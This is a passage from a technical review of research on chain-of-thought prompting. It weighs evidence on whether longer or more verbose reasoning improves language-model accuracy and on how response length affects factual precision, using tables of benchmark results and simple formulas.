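| Self-verification | A check on the form or plausibility of the answer | Four words must give four letters |
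| Make an equation | The problem in symbols | x + 5 − 63 = 14 |

Jin and colleagues wanted to change the number of steps without adding information. Restating the question comes close to this, but their other methods also add information or structure. A solver who knows that the answer must have four letters can reject one with three. An equation organises the problem and can make the next calculation easier. Explaining that Tokyo is Japan's capital introduces a fact not in the question. Wang and Reid (2026) reproduced the benefit of longer reasoning only in part, and they raise the same objection to rereading and self-verification in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* GPT-4 was also stronger than the model under test, so its rewriting may have improved the reasoning in other ways.

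The main tests used GPT-3.5-turbo-1106, a chat model from 2023. Jin and colleagues lengthened both handwritten demonstrations and those from Auto-CoT, in which the model writes the solutions itself. The first five rows of the table are arithmetic or algebra tasks, while StrategyQA consists of factual questions. In the letter task, a model joins the last letters of several words, and in the coin task, it tracks whether a coin is still heads up.

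| Test set | Handwritten | Handwritten, more steps | Automatic | Automatic, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 93.5% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 97.2% |
| GSM8K | 64.7% | 70.1% | 65.8% | 78.8% |
| AQuA | 55.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| SingleEq | 92.1% | 89.0% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| SVAMP | 82.3% | 85.2% | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| StrategyQA | 65.3% | 68.9% | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| Letters | 75.0% | 77.8% | 73.5% | 71.2% |
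| Coin | 92.7% | 97.3% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

Accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 comparisons, and rose most on GSM8K with automatic demonstrations. It fell by about 3 points on SingleEq with handwritten demonstrations. With automatic demonstrations, it fell by 2.3 points on the letter task and 1 point on AQuA.

These figures favour the longer demonstrations because Jin and colleagues report the best number of added steps for each test set. Someone who had to choose the number in advance would probably see smaller gains. This makes the three losses more striking, since even the best setting scored below the original. Jin and colleagues write that accuracy improved on all the test sets as they added up to six steps, and they describe the relationship as linear, but their own table does not support so strong a claim.

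Much of the benefit also appeared without any demonstrations. Jin and colleagues added "you must think more steps" to the zero-shot instruction to think step by step. On GSM8K this raised accuracy from 64.1% to 76.1%, higher than with the lengthened handwritten demonstrations and close to the result with the lengthened automatic ones. On StrategyQA it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 72.6%, higher than with any of the demonstrations. It made no difference on SingleEq, SVAMP or the letter task.

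They also compared three models on GSM8K with up to ten added steps. Text-davinci-002, an older model that started with the lowest accuracy, gained the most. GPT-4 started highest, and its accuracy did not fall at any number of added steps. The weakest model's large gain is consistent with the lack of benefit in Fu and colleagues' small models, because text-davinci-002 was already large enough to use a chain of thought.

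### Shortened, altered and incorrect examples

Accuracy fell when Jin and colleagues removed reasoning steps from the examples, as expected if added steps help. They repeatedly picked two neighbouring sentences in an example and had GPT-4 merge them into one, as concisely as possible and without losing information. This lowered accuracy to roughly the level reached with no examples and only the instruction to think step by step.

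The size of this drop depends on the test set. On GSM8K, the original demonstrations scored 64.7% and 65.8%, only slightly above the zero-shot instruction's 64.1%, so losing their entire benefit would be a small drop. The gap was wider on StrategyQA, where the zero-shot instruction scored 58.3% and the original demonstrations scored 65.3%. Merging sentences reduces the number of both words and sentences, so the test can't show whether the model needed the separate steps or the fuller wording.

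In another test, every demonstration contained one mistake. In an arithmetic example, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38. The altered solution gives the equation 10 + 8 = 48, then continues with 10 + 38 = 48. Such mistakes had very little effect on arithmetic accuracy, but on logic problems such as the coin task, one false step often disrupted the whole chain of thought.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the length of a reasoning chain matters more than its factual accuracy. The arithmetic test is too mild to establish that, because the next sentence still gives the correct calculation and the final answer is right. The printed factual example has a more serious error. It correctly places Tokyo in Japan and the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, notes that the sea separates them, and concludes that a person can take a taxi from one to the other. In all these tests, they measured the accuracy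 of the final answers but did not count false statements in the model's reasoning, so the results do not show that errors in a demonstration are harmless.

The researchers also altered the questions in the demonstrations, sometimes so much that the demonstrations no longer made sense. In one, Wendy uploads 66 pictures and puts 89 of them into a single album, while the solution starts from 54 pictures. With lengthened demonstrations, these changes lowered GSM8K accuracy from 70.1% to 69.6% for the handwritten set and from 78.8% to 75.2% for the automatic set. This fits Min and colleagues' earlier finding that models can use the form of a demonstration even when its content is wrong. But the automatic set's 3.6-point loss, more than a quarter of the gain from the added steps, suggests that content also affected accuracy.

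### Do hard questions gain more than easy ones?

Fu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether nine-step examples help most on questions that need about nine steps. In the text of their paper, they write that complex and simple demonstrations did about equally well on hard questions and that the clearer gains came on questions with fewer steps, a trend they describe on both GSM8K and MathQA. In the caption to the figure that plots the same results, they write that simple demonstrations did better on GSM8K questions of three steps or fewer, while complex demonstrations did better on harder ones.

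The two accounts are compatible for MathQA, since complex demonstrations have an advantage in most groups according to the caption. They contradict each other for GSM8K, and the paper does not resolve the conflict, so it can't be used as evidence for either view of GSM8K.

Jin and colleagues conclude that simple tasks need fewer reasoning steps and complex tasks gain more from additional ones. Their table loosely fits this conclusion, with large gains on GSM8K and small gains or a loss on SingleEq. But a model that already scores 92% can gain at most 8 percentage points, so easy test sets would show small gains in any case. The loss on AQuA, one of the hardest sets, does not fit the pattern.

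Better evidence on easy problems comes from a separate group. In *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested both the original handwritten demonstrations and Fu and colleagues' complex ones on six arithmetic and algebra datasets to get a baseline for another method.

| Test set | text-davinci-002, handwritten | text-davinci-002, complex | text-davinci-003, handwritten | text-davinci-003, complex |
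|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | 85.8% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| SingleEq | 89.7% | 87.7% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| MultiArith | 89.1% | 89.8% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| SVAMP | 72.9% | 70.4% | 81.0% | 77.4% |
| GSM8K | 49.5% | 57.6% | 56.1% | 67.0% |
| AQuA | 44.4% | 37.4% | 44.0% | 48.8% |

Accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points on GSM8K but fell by 1 to 4 points on AddSub, SingleEq and SVAMP with both models. A ceiling can explain a small gain on easy problems but not a loss, so the long demonstrations seem to have hurt accuracy somewhat on those problems. Average accuracy over the six sets changed little, falling by 1 point for text-davinci-002 and rising by 1.3 points for text-davinci-003.

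The number of steps is a more likely explanation for the complex demonstrations' advantage on GSM8K than a closer match to the questions. The complex demonstrations came from the GSM8K training set, but so did Fu and colleagues' random demonstrations, which scored about the same as the handwritten ones. The AQuA results don't fit any simple rule about difficulty, because one model gained 4.8 points there and the other lost 7.

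These comparisons are between test sets, which differ in more than difficulty. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) instead compared easy and hard questions within GSM8K. They gave Llama-2-70b, an untuned model, eight demonstrations, each with either two to three steps or six to eleven. They repeated the test with five selections of demonstrations, which makes the result less dependent on any one selection.

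Their measure is the share of the benefit from hard demonstrations that easy ones also provide:

share = (accuracy with easy − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard − accuracy with none)

Hard demonstrations did somewhat better than easy ones on hard GSM8K questions, where easy demonstrations produced 79% of the accuracy gain that hard ones did over using no demonstrations. For example, if a model scored 5% with no demonstrations, 20% with easy ones and 25% with hard ones, this share would be 15/20, or 75%. Easy demonstrations did better on easy and medium questions, which brought the share to 98% over the whole test set. The margins of error were wide, at plus or minus 60 percentage points for the hard questions and 39 for the whole set.

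This agrees with Fu and colleagues' caption on where the gain occurs, but not with their finding that complex demonstrations help overall. The experiments used different models and defined hard and easy differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Hase and colleagues ran the same comparison on StrategyQA, where a question's difficulty is the number of facts it combines. On hard questions, demonstrations with one or two facts provided 72% of the benefit of demonstrations with four or five. Over the whole set, they provided 87%. The 72% figure has a margin of error of 93 points, so it is almost no evidence either way. For factual questions, it remains unclear which level of difficulty gains most from longer reasoning.

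Results from planning are mixed too. *NATURAL PLAN* (2024) includes a task in which a model plans a trip through several cities. The prompt contained five examples with either two fewer or two more cities than the trip in question. Examples with fewer cities generally worked better, but for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, examples with more cities worked better on trips of five to eight cities.

Small models can also do worse on easy questions when the examples are too demanding. *AdaptMI* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) varied the skills involved in the examples rather than the number of steps. A model first answered each question after a fixed set of five examples, then a second model scored the answers to sort the questions into easy and difficult. With examples matched to the skills each question required, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 48.0% on difficult GSM8K questions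 but fell from 96.3% to 83.2% on easy ones. Its answers to easy questions tended to become longer and contain more errors.

Part of this contrast comes from how the questions were sorted. A question counted as easy if the model had done well on it with the fixed examples, so almost any other prompt would look worse on those questions. With randomly chosen examples, the model scored 90.6% on them. It did worse still with skill-matched examples, which suggests that these do lower accuracy on easy questions. When He and colleagues kept the fixed examples for easy questions and used skill-matched ones only for difficult questions, the model's overall accuracy on GSM8K was 72.9%, compared with 71.5% for fixed examples alone and 66.1% for skill-matched examples throughout. This approach required the model to answer each difficult question twice.

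## Is it the length of the reasoning that helps, or what it says?

Most of the evidence on arithmetic suggests that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. Extra text helps when it adds a needed step, checks a result or clarifies how the quantities are related, while padding adds little or nothing. On factual questions, more verbose reasoning has sometimes lowered accuracy. The most careful tests changed the reasoning on the question being answered, not in the demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence about few-shot prompts.

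### Content or computation

A longer chain of thought could help a model in two ways. The written steps hold results that later steps can use. The extra tokens also give the model more computation, because it does a fixed amount of work for each token it reads or writes. Wang and Reid call these the semantic-trace and forward-pass-computation hypotheses, but this report uses the plainer names "content account" and "computation account".

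If only the content matters, replacing the reasoning with padding of the same length should remove the benefit, and cutting words without losing any steps should not lower accuracy. If only the number of tokens matters, padding should work about as well as reasoning. Earlier studies reviewed by Wang and Reid found that models can use meaningless filler on some algorithmic tasks, but only after special training.

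In *Time-for-Accuracy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues offer a more refined version of the computation account. They treat the number of steps as a limit on how much work a model can do in sequence, and estimate how much of that work matters by deleting steps to see which ones the answer needed. By this measure, an intermediate sum counts but a restatement of the question may not, so this version's prediction is close to the content account's.

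### Demonstrations with invalid reasoning

Jin and colleagues put only mild mistakes into their demonstrations. But in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the reasoning in every demonstration so that it no longer led to the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one starts with the 10 more chocolates that the sister has than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

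They tested text-davinci-002 on 800 arithmetic questions from GSM8K and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that link several facts. The Bamboogle score, F1, gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Reasoning in the demonstrations | GSM8K accuracy | Bamboogle F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5% | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5% | 39.4 |
| Valid, but in scrambled order | 23.1% | 33.8 |
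| About a different problem | 11.0% | 23.9 |

The invalid demonstrations produced about three-quarters of the gain that valid ones did on both tasks. When the model got the right answer, its own reasoning was almost always sound, so it was not copying the invalid logic. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason in training, and that the demonstrations mainly showed it what form the output should take.

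Length alone can't explain the results in the table, however. The demonstrations about a different problem still contained several sentences of calculation, but they led to lower accuracy on GSM8K than demonstrations with no reasoning. The researchers read 20 of the model's answers in this condition and found that 15 had drifted to another subject. These demonstrations also ended with the wrong final answer, which may account for part of the drop. Accuracy was 32.8% when the demonstrations had the right numbers and final answer but off-topic wording.

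One of the invalid factual demonstrations gives a historical figure, Rudra Shah, the wrong father. With invalid demonstrations, the model still found 44.4% of the correct intermediate names on Bamboogle, compared with 45.2% with valid ones. This measure doesn't count false claims in the reasoning, so it can't show whether the model fabricated more with invalid demonstrations.

One objection was that these experiments used too few tasks, and ones that were too easy. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and again found similar gains from valid and invalid reasoning. They also found logical errors in some demonstrations that earlier researchers had treated as valid.

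On other tasks, false content greatly reduced accuracy. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) altered one part of the demonstrations at a time and tested PaLM-62B, a smaller version of Google's PaLM. Besides GSM8K and date calculations, they used a task in which the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." The unaltered demonstration says that Murray is a basketball player and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball.

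| Reasoning in the demonstrations | GSM8K | Dates | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 31.6% | 71.1% |
| Normal | 27.4% | 45.2% | 93.7% |
| False equations, dates or facts | 24.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| Unusual word order | 23.2% | 30.8% | 68.3% |
| Bare equations or similar | 10.0% | 33.5% | 74.1% |

False equations in the examples lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3 points, but naming the wrong sport lowered accuracy on the sports task by nearly 48 points, to far below the score with no reasoning. The sports task depends on comparing two facts, and an example that assigns a basketball move to soccer hides that comparison. *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh, 2023), the published version of the study, concludes that examples need to be accurate when their accuracy shows the model what the task is. Inaccurate examples improved performance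 on some tasks.

Neither account easily explains the row for unusual word order. A sentence such as "With 5 toys, Shawn started" has the same content as the original and about the same length, but phrasing the reasoning this way removed its whole benefit on dates and sports. Familiar phrasing evidently matters too. Bare equations also removed the benefit on GSM8K, much as the equations-only demonstrations did for LittleLearner. But when Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh shortened the reasoning by more than 20% while keeping the parts that seemed to matter, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

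False steps also differ from the additional facts in the verbose Bach answer, which are true but unnecessary. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) treats the two as separate kinds of noise. Its example of a true but irrelevant remark is about the genetic overlap between siblings, when the question only asks how family members are related.

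### Short and long answers with the same plan

Studies that compare a model's short and long answers to the same question have found opposite results. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models' shortest answer to a maths question was right more often than their longest, by up to 34.5 percentage points. Fu and colleagues found the opposite when they voted among the longest answers from 2022 models.

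But long answers may result from difficulty. Suppose a model answers the library question ten times. When it reads the question correctly, it writes two lines. When it misreads the question, it starts again, tries another method and is more likely to end up with a wrong answer. Its long answers will then be less accurate even if their length doesn't cause the errors.

Wang and Reid tried to remove this problem by pairing a short answer with a long one only if both followed the same plan. They sampled many answers to each question from 25 models and used them unedited. The longer answer in each pair had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter. A language model judged whether two answers shared a plan, with the numbers hidden so that it compared methods and not results. The main test set was MATH-500, a collection of competition mathematics problems.

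Before the pairing, longer answers from Qwen3-4B were less likely to be correct; the correlation between length and correctness was −0.25. Among answers with the same plan, this correlation almost disappeared. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the longer answers were, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judging as a check.

| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
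|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 [1.0, 2.7] | +3.2 [2.2, 4.3] |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 [−1.0, 0.0] | −0.7 [−1.2, −0.1] |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 [−1.6, 2.3] | −2.4 [−4.6, −0.2] |

Extra length made almost no difference for the independently trained reasoning models, such as Qwen3 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, gained about 2 to 3 points. Other models built from the same base with the same recipe did not gain, so Wang and Reid attribute the effect to something specific to the weights DeepSeek released. The two judges disagreed about models without reasoning training, and Opus scored the longer answers slightly lower.

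Wang and Reid tested about 13 models on GSM8K, and length helped some of them more. The gain was 4.6 points for both an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek and Qwen3-0.6B with its reasoning mode off, and 7.9 points for Mistral-7B. Of these, Qwen3-0.6B and Mistral-7B are the closest match to the models in the older few-shot experiments, because they are small and run without a reasoning phase.

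A language model labelled the extra material in each long answer, without knowing which answer was correct, to show what the added tokens contributed. For the library question, a long answer could repeat that there are 4 shelves with 12 books on each, or check the result by adding 33 and 15 to get back to 48. Repetition and elaboration were no more common when the longer answer was correct than when the shorter one was. In the DeepSeek models, checking a result or plugging it back into the problem was more common when the longer answer was correct. The same was true of checking in the independently trained models, although they gained nothing overall from length. Word counts that did not rely on a language model gave similar results.

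This is a correlation, so it does not prove that adding a check to an answer would make it more accurate. An attempt that is going well may be easier to check. Still, the correlation is a reason to expect little from a demonstration that is long only because it repeats the question.

### The same reasoning in fewer or more words

In the other half of the study, Wang and Reid controlled the wording directly. A model first answered a question, and then either the same model or Qwen3-32B rewrote its reasoning in both a concise and a verbose style. In one problem, someone has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles what is left. The concise version is three equations, while the verbose one narrates each event along with its calculation. The tested model then saw the question with one of the two versions and completed the phrase "The answer is".

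Wang and Reid hid the numbers in the reasoning so the models could not copy the answer. They tested four models on eight question sets, nearly the same ones Jin and colleagues used. The table shows how many percentage points the verbose version added, based on the rewrites that a language-model judge accepted as equivalent.

| Test set | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
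| GSM8K | +2.7 | +1.4 | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | +6.9 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| MultiArith | +1.4 | +0.2 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| SVAMP | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +2.8 |
| AQuA | 0.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Letters | +27.6 | +3.0 | +4.7 | +4.0 |
| Coin | +2.6 | −2.1 | −20.6 | +16.4 |
| StrategyQA | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.3 | +5.7 |

Wang and Reid describe the typical gain as 1 to 4 points. Verbose reasoning helped every model on the letter task. On the coin task and on StrategyQA's factual questions, it helped two models and hurt the other two.

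They count 25 of the 32 combinations of model and test set as positive, which they call a partial replication of Jin and colleagues. This count is generous because the 20 arithmetic and algebra combinations were each checked for equivalence in two ways, and a gain under either check was enough. If verbosity had no effect and each check were independently as likely to show a gain as a loss, about 21 of the 32 would still count as positive. Both checks showed a gain in 12 of the 20. The individual gains are better evidence than the count, and several are too large to be chance, such as the 2.7 points for OLMo on GSM8K.

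### Why the two checks disagreed

A verbose rewrite can easily add or lose a calculation, so Wang and Reid used two methods to check whether each rewrite still contained the original reasoning. A statistical classifier, which they call a validator, compared the calculations in the original and the rewrite, but it worked only on arithmetic and algebra. The language-model judge used for the table above could handle every task.

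The classifier usually gave gains three to four times as large as the judge's. On GSM8K, the benefit of verbosity across the four models ranged from 2.1 to 6.9 points with the classifier and from −1.9 to 2.7 with the judge. In five combinations, the classifier showed a gain while the judge showed none or a loss.

The two checks had opposite biases. Among GSM8K rewrites by Qwen3-32B, the classifier accepted 28.8% of the concise versions but 12.9% of the verbose ones. Relative length was one of its six inputs, so length alone could lower a rewrite's chance of acceptance. The judge accepted verbose rewrites more often than concise ones, by 2 to 34 percentage points depending on the task.

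Each check therefore measured the effect on a different selection of texts. The few verbose rewrites that passed the classifier may have been unusually clear, which would make verbosity look better. Verbosity would look worse if the judge accepted fluent rewrites with altered reasoning, as it may have done in some cases. When Wang and Reid kept only the rewrites that both the classifier and the judge had accepted, the effects shrank by about half. The gain for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K was still 1.3 points, and none of the effects clearly reversed.

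It also mattered which model wrote the rewrites. OLMo gained 0.6 points on GSM8K from its own verbose rewrites but 4.1 from Qwen3-32B's. Wang and Reid take this as a sign that prose quality matters, but Qwen3-32B's verbose rewrites were also typically 17% to 45% longer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of length.

Hiding the numbers may also give verbose text an advantage that it would lack in ordinary use. Without its numbers, the concise toy solution is little more than a plus, a minus and a multiplication sign, while the verbose one still describes buying, giving away and doubling. In a harsher version of the test, the gains from verbosity grew by a median factor of 3.24. Qwen3-4B's gain on SVAMP, for example, rose from 0.5 points to 22.6. Wang and Reid treat these larger figures as a stress test, not as estimates of normal performance. They describe both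 versions as replacing all the numbers, so it is unclear what made one harsher.

### Padding, errors and compression

Wang and Reid tested padding in a separate experiment on GSM8K. They had Qwen3-32B rewrite correct solutions at several lengths, then gave each model all but the final calculation. One version padded the concise solution from about 19 words to 119 with fluent text that contained no reasoning. They compared this padded version with a verbose solution of about 139 words. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

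| Model | Padded minus concise | Verbose minus padded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Wang and Reid conclude that padding recovers none of the benefit of verbose reasoning, which holds for five of the six models. The exception, Mistral-7B, gained 4.9 points from padding, about a sixth of its gain from the verbose solution. For models without special training, this is strong evidence against the idea that extra tokens help simply by allowing more computation. It is weaker evidence that verbosity itself helps, because this experiment skipped the equivalence checks and the longer solutions may have contained more reasoning.

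Going from no reasoning to a concise solution usually helped most, adding 5 to 73 points depending on the model. Going from the concise solution to the longest version, about 285 words, added another 33 points for Mistral-7B, which had scored 48% with the concise solution, but only 2 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had scored 97%. In another test, Wang and Reid compressed a model's own reasoning from about 300 words to 27 while keeping its calculations, and found no detectable loss of accuracy on 300 problems.

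Results again differed on factual questions. On StrategyQA, the longest version lowered accuracy relative to the concise one for two of the four models, by 4.4 points for Phi-3-mini and 3.6 for Yi-1.5-9B. These two models come from different families, and both had gained from verbose reasoning on GSM8K. Wang and Reid did not count false statements, so fabricated claims are only one possible explanation for the loss.

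Replacing one correct step in the supplied reasoning with an incorrect one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points on GSM8K. On StrategyQA, the same change left the models 9 to 34 points below their scores with no reasoning, and close to chance on yes-or-no questions. By contrast, errors in the demonstrations had often done little harm. A demonstration shows a model how to answer, so the model can ignore a false detail in it, whereas a false step about the current question becomes part of the evidence for the answer.

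This difference also limits what the study shows about few-shot prompts. Wang and Reid varied the chain of thought for the question being answered and did not compare demonstrations. The supplied text was also unlike the models' own writing. In a pilot with 335 verbose rewrites, none began with a token that the tested model would have generated. The pairs of natural answers avoid that problem, but they don't show whether a verbose demonstration would lead a model to write useful checks or just more words.

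Some evidence suggests that length is what helps. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared 31 prompts that asked for reasoning in different forms, including bullet points, numbers only and Chinese. On a set of maths questions, nearly all the prompts fell on the same curve relating average length to accuracy, and the paper concludes that length is the main influence. But the prompts did not hold the content of the reasoning constant. An instruction that makes an answer much shorter will probably remove some steps along with the connecting words, so a similar curve could appear even if accuracy depended on content.

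### Why accuracy can peak at a middle length

Even useful steps can become too numerous. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, argue that splitting a problem makes each step easier but also creates more places to go wrong. They measure length in steps, so their argument does not concern wordiness. Their formula for the accuracy of a solution with N steps is:

A(N) = α × [(1 − E) × (1 − σ)]ᴺ

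E is the chance of answering a step wrongly, and it falls as the steps become smaller. σ is the chance of setting up the wrong step, which stays the same however many steps there are. α is a constant. The expression in square brackets is the chance of completing one step correctly, and raising it to the power N gives the chance of completing all N steps correctly.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the total chance of error at each step is 0.6/N² + 0.02, and α is 1.

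| Steps | Chance of error per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 17% | 69% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 76% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 80% |
| 12 | 2.4% | 75% |
| 24 | 2.1% | 60% |

The first few splits help greatly because reasoning in a single step is error-prone. After six steps, further splitting hardly reduces the error at each step, while every new step adds the fixed 2% risk. Without that fixed risk, accuracy in this example would keep rising with the number of steps.

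For arithmetic with T operations, Wu and colleagues assume that E = T/(N × M), where M measures how much the model can handle in a single step. They also assume that σ grows in proportion to T. The best number of steps is then:

N* = (T/M) × Z/(Z + 1)

Z is a number below −1 that depends on how close the problem's difficulty is to the maximum the model has trained for. A model that can handle twice as much per step does best with half as many steps. Wu and colleagues also prove that harder problems need more steps and that each step should do more work.

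They tested the idea by training small GPT-2 models to add long lists of digits, with a special token that set how many additions to do in each step. This changed the number of steps without adding padding. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy rose from 68% with 24 steps to 89% with 12, 94% with 8, 95% with 6 and 96% with 5. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers then moved the model towards five-step solutions.

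The evidence from ordinary language models is less clear-cut. Wu and colleagues used three sets of eight demonstrations, from simple to complex, to get solutions of different lengths to hard competition mathematics questions, and sampled 20 solutions with each set. Accuracy peaked at about 14 steps for Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 4 for Qwen2.5-72B. These figures are rough because they come from 30 questions per model and group the solutions into bins five steps wide. The best length tended to be longer for harder questions, with a correlation of 0.57 for the smallest model and 0.30 to 0.47 for four others. Multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics showed similar trends.

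For the 72B model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. Choosing the best length after seeing the results exaggerates this gap. Wu and colleagues also did not match the solutions by plan, so some of the longest may come from attempts that were already failing. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that accuracy on a given question rises with length up to a point and then falls, but the same caution applies to that result.

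Two other theories reach similar conclusions through different arguments. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) treats length as a trade-off between underfitting and overfitting, and finds that the best length increases with problem difficulty and decreases with model capacity. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts shorter reasoning for more capable models. But it found no clear best length on the hardest group of competition problems it tested, although too much reasoning could still lower accuracy.

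The idea of a best length fits some of the few-shot results on arithmetic. Nine-step demonstrations raised accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it on several easier datasets, as the theory would predict if the demonstrations led models to split easy problems into too many steps. The theory fits less well with the finding that very small models gained nothing from complex demonstrations, since it predicts that weaker models need more steps. Those models may have made errors so often at each step that no number of steps could help.

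The formula also doesn't allow for mistakes to be corrected. Under it, any mistake makes the final answer wrong, so a step that checks earlier work only adds another chance of error. In Wang and Reid's results, however, checks were the kind of extra text most closely linked to correct answers. The formula is therefore a better guide to how finely a demonstration should divide a calculation than to whether it should end with a check.

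## Do longer answers contain more false statements, and do short ones avoid them?

Longer answers to factual questions usually contain more false statements, partly because they contain more claims, but the share of claims that are false can also rise. Short answers avoid many of these errors but also leave out true details. Instructions to be brief can also make a model more likely to accept a false assumption in the question. The main experiments controlled answer length with instructions rather than few-shot examples, so they show what may happen when a model writes at length for any reason.

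### How researchers count false claims

Researchers usually measure factual precision by having a language model split the text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. The sentence "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" contains three: his nationality, profession and date of birth. Each statement is then checked against a source. If the source supports 57 of 60 statements, precision is 95%.

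Whether a claim is marked as supported can depend on the source used to check it. An early method called FActScore checks every claim in a biography against a single Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it marked the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported. The claim is true, but Flaherty's page does not mention it. A later method, SAFE, runs several Google searches for each claim, which is slow and can return misleading fragments of web pages. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sources in a method called BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for each claim that Wikipedia does not support. Three people also checked 786 claims from 18 biographies by hand so that the methods could be compared.

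| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

Even BAFE's results differed from human judgments on about one claim in nine. Mistakes would not create a trend if they were equally common at every length, but longer answers may include more obscure details. If true but obscure details are harder to find online, the method will count some of them as false and exaggerate the decline in precision.

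### Biographies of 100 to 500 words

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people, some of them obscure. The prompts differed only in the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In a second test, on 140 other subjects such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

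The number of false claims grows much faster than readers might expect from these seemingly small percentage declines. The table applies the biography results to a hypothetical case with ten claims per 100 words.

| Words | Claims | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 94.5% | 9.45 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 20 | 92.2% | 18.44 | 1.56 |
| 500 | 50 | 90.5% | 45.25 | 4.75 |

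The longest biography has five times as many claims as the shortest but about 8.6 times as many false ones:

5 × (9.5% / 5.5%) ≈ 8.6

The ratio is the same for any density of claims, as long as the density doesn't change with length. For the other subjects, the same calculation gives about 8.2. If precision had stayed at 94.5%, the 500-word biography would have had 2.75 false claims. So slightly more than half of the added errors come from writing more, and the rest from lower precision.

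Most of the loss in precision seems to occur early. If we treat the longer biographies as extensions of the shorter ones, which is only roughly true, about 10% of the claims added between 100 and 200 words are false, and about 11% of those added between 200 and 500. Sentence-level results from Zhao and colleagues fit this pattern, with precision of 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all the sentences after the first. The opening usually covers basic facts such as nationality and profession, so each claim is more likely to be false once the model goes beyond them.

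The number of true claims in the table also grows nearly fivefold, but precision does not reflect this increase. A biography that says only "Bach was a composer" has 100% precision but tells the reader very little. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore also measures recall, the share of relevant facts from reference sources that an answer includes, and accounts for each fact's importance. Whether a longer answer is better depends on its purpose. A reader who wants a biography of Bach may accept a few errors in exchange for many more facts, but a reader who asks whether he could have heard Beethoven needs only the dates of Bach's death and Beethoven's birth.

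### Why precision falls

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes on the biographies. Early errors might lead to later ones, a long preceding text might make the model less accurate, or the model might run out of facts it knows well.

To look for errors that lead to others, they marked each unsupported claim as 1 and each supported claim as 0, then calculated how strongly claims k places apart were correlated:

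rₖ = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ(xₜ − x̄)²

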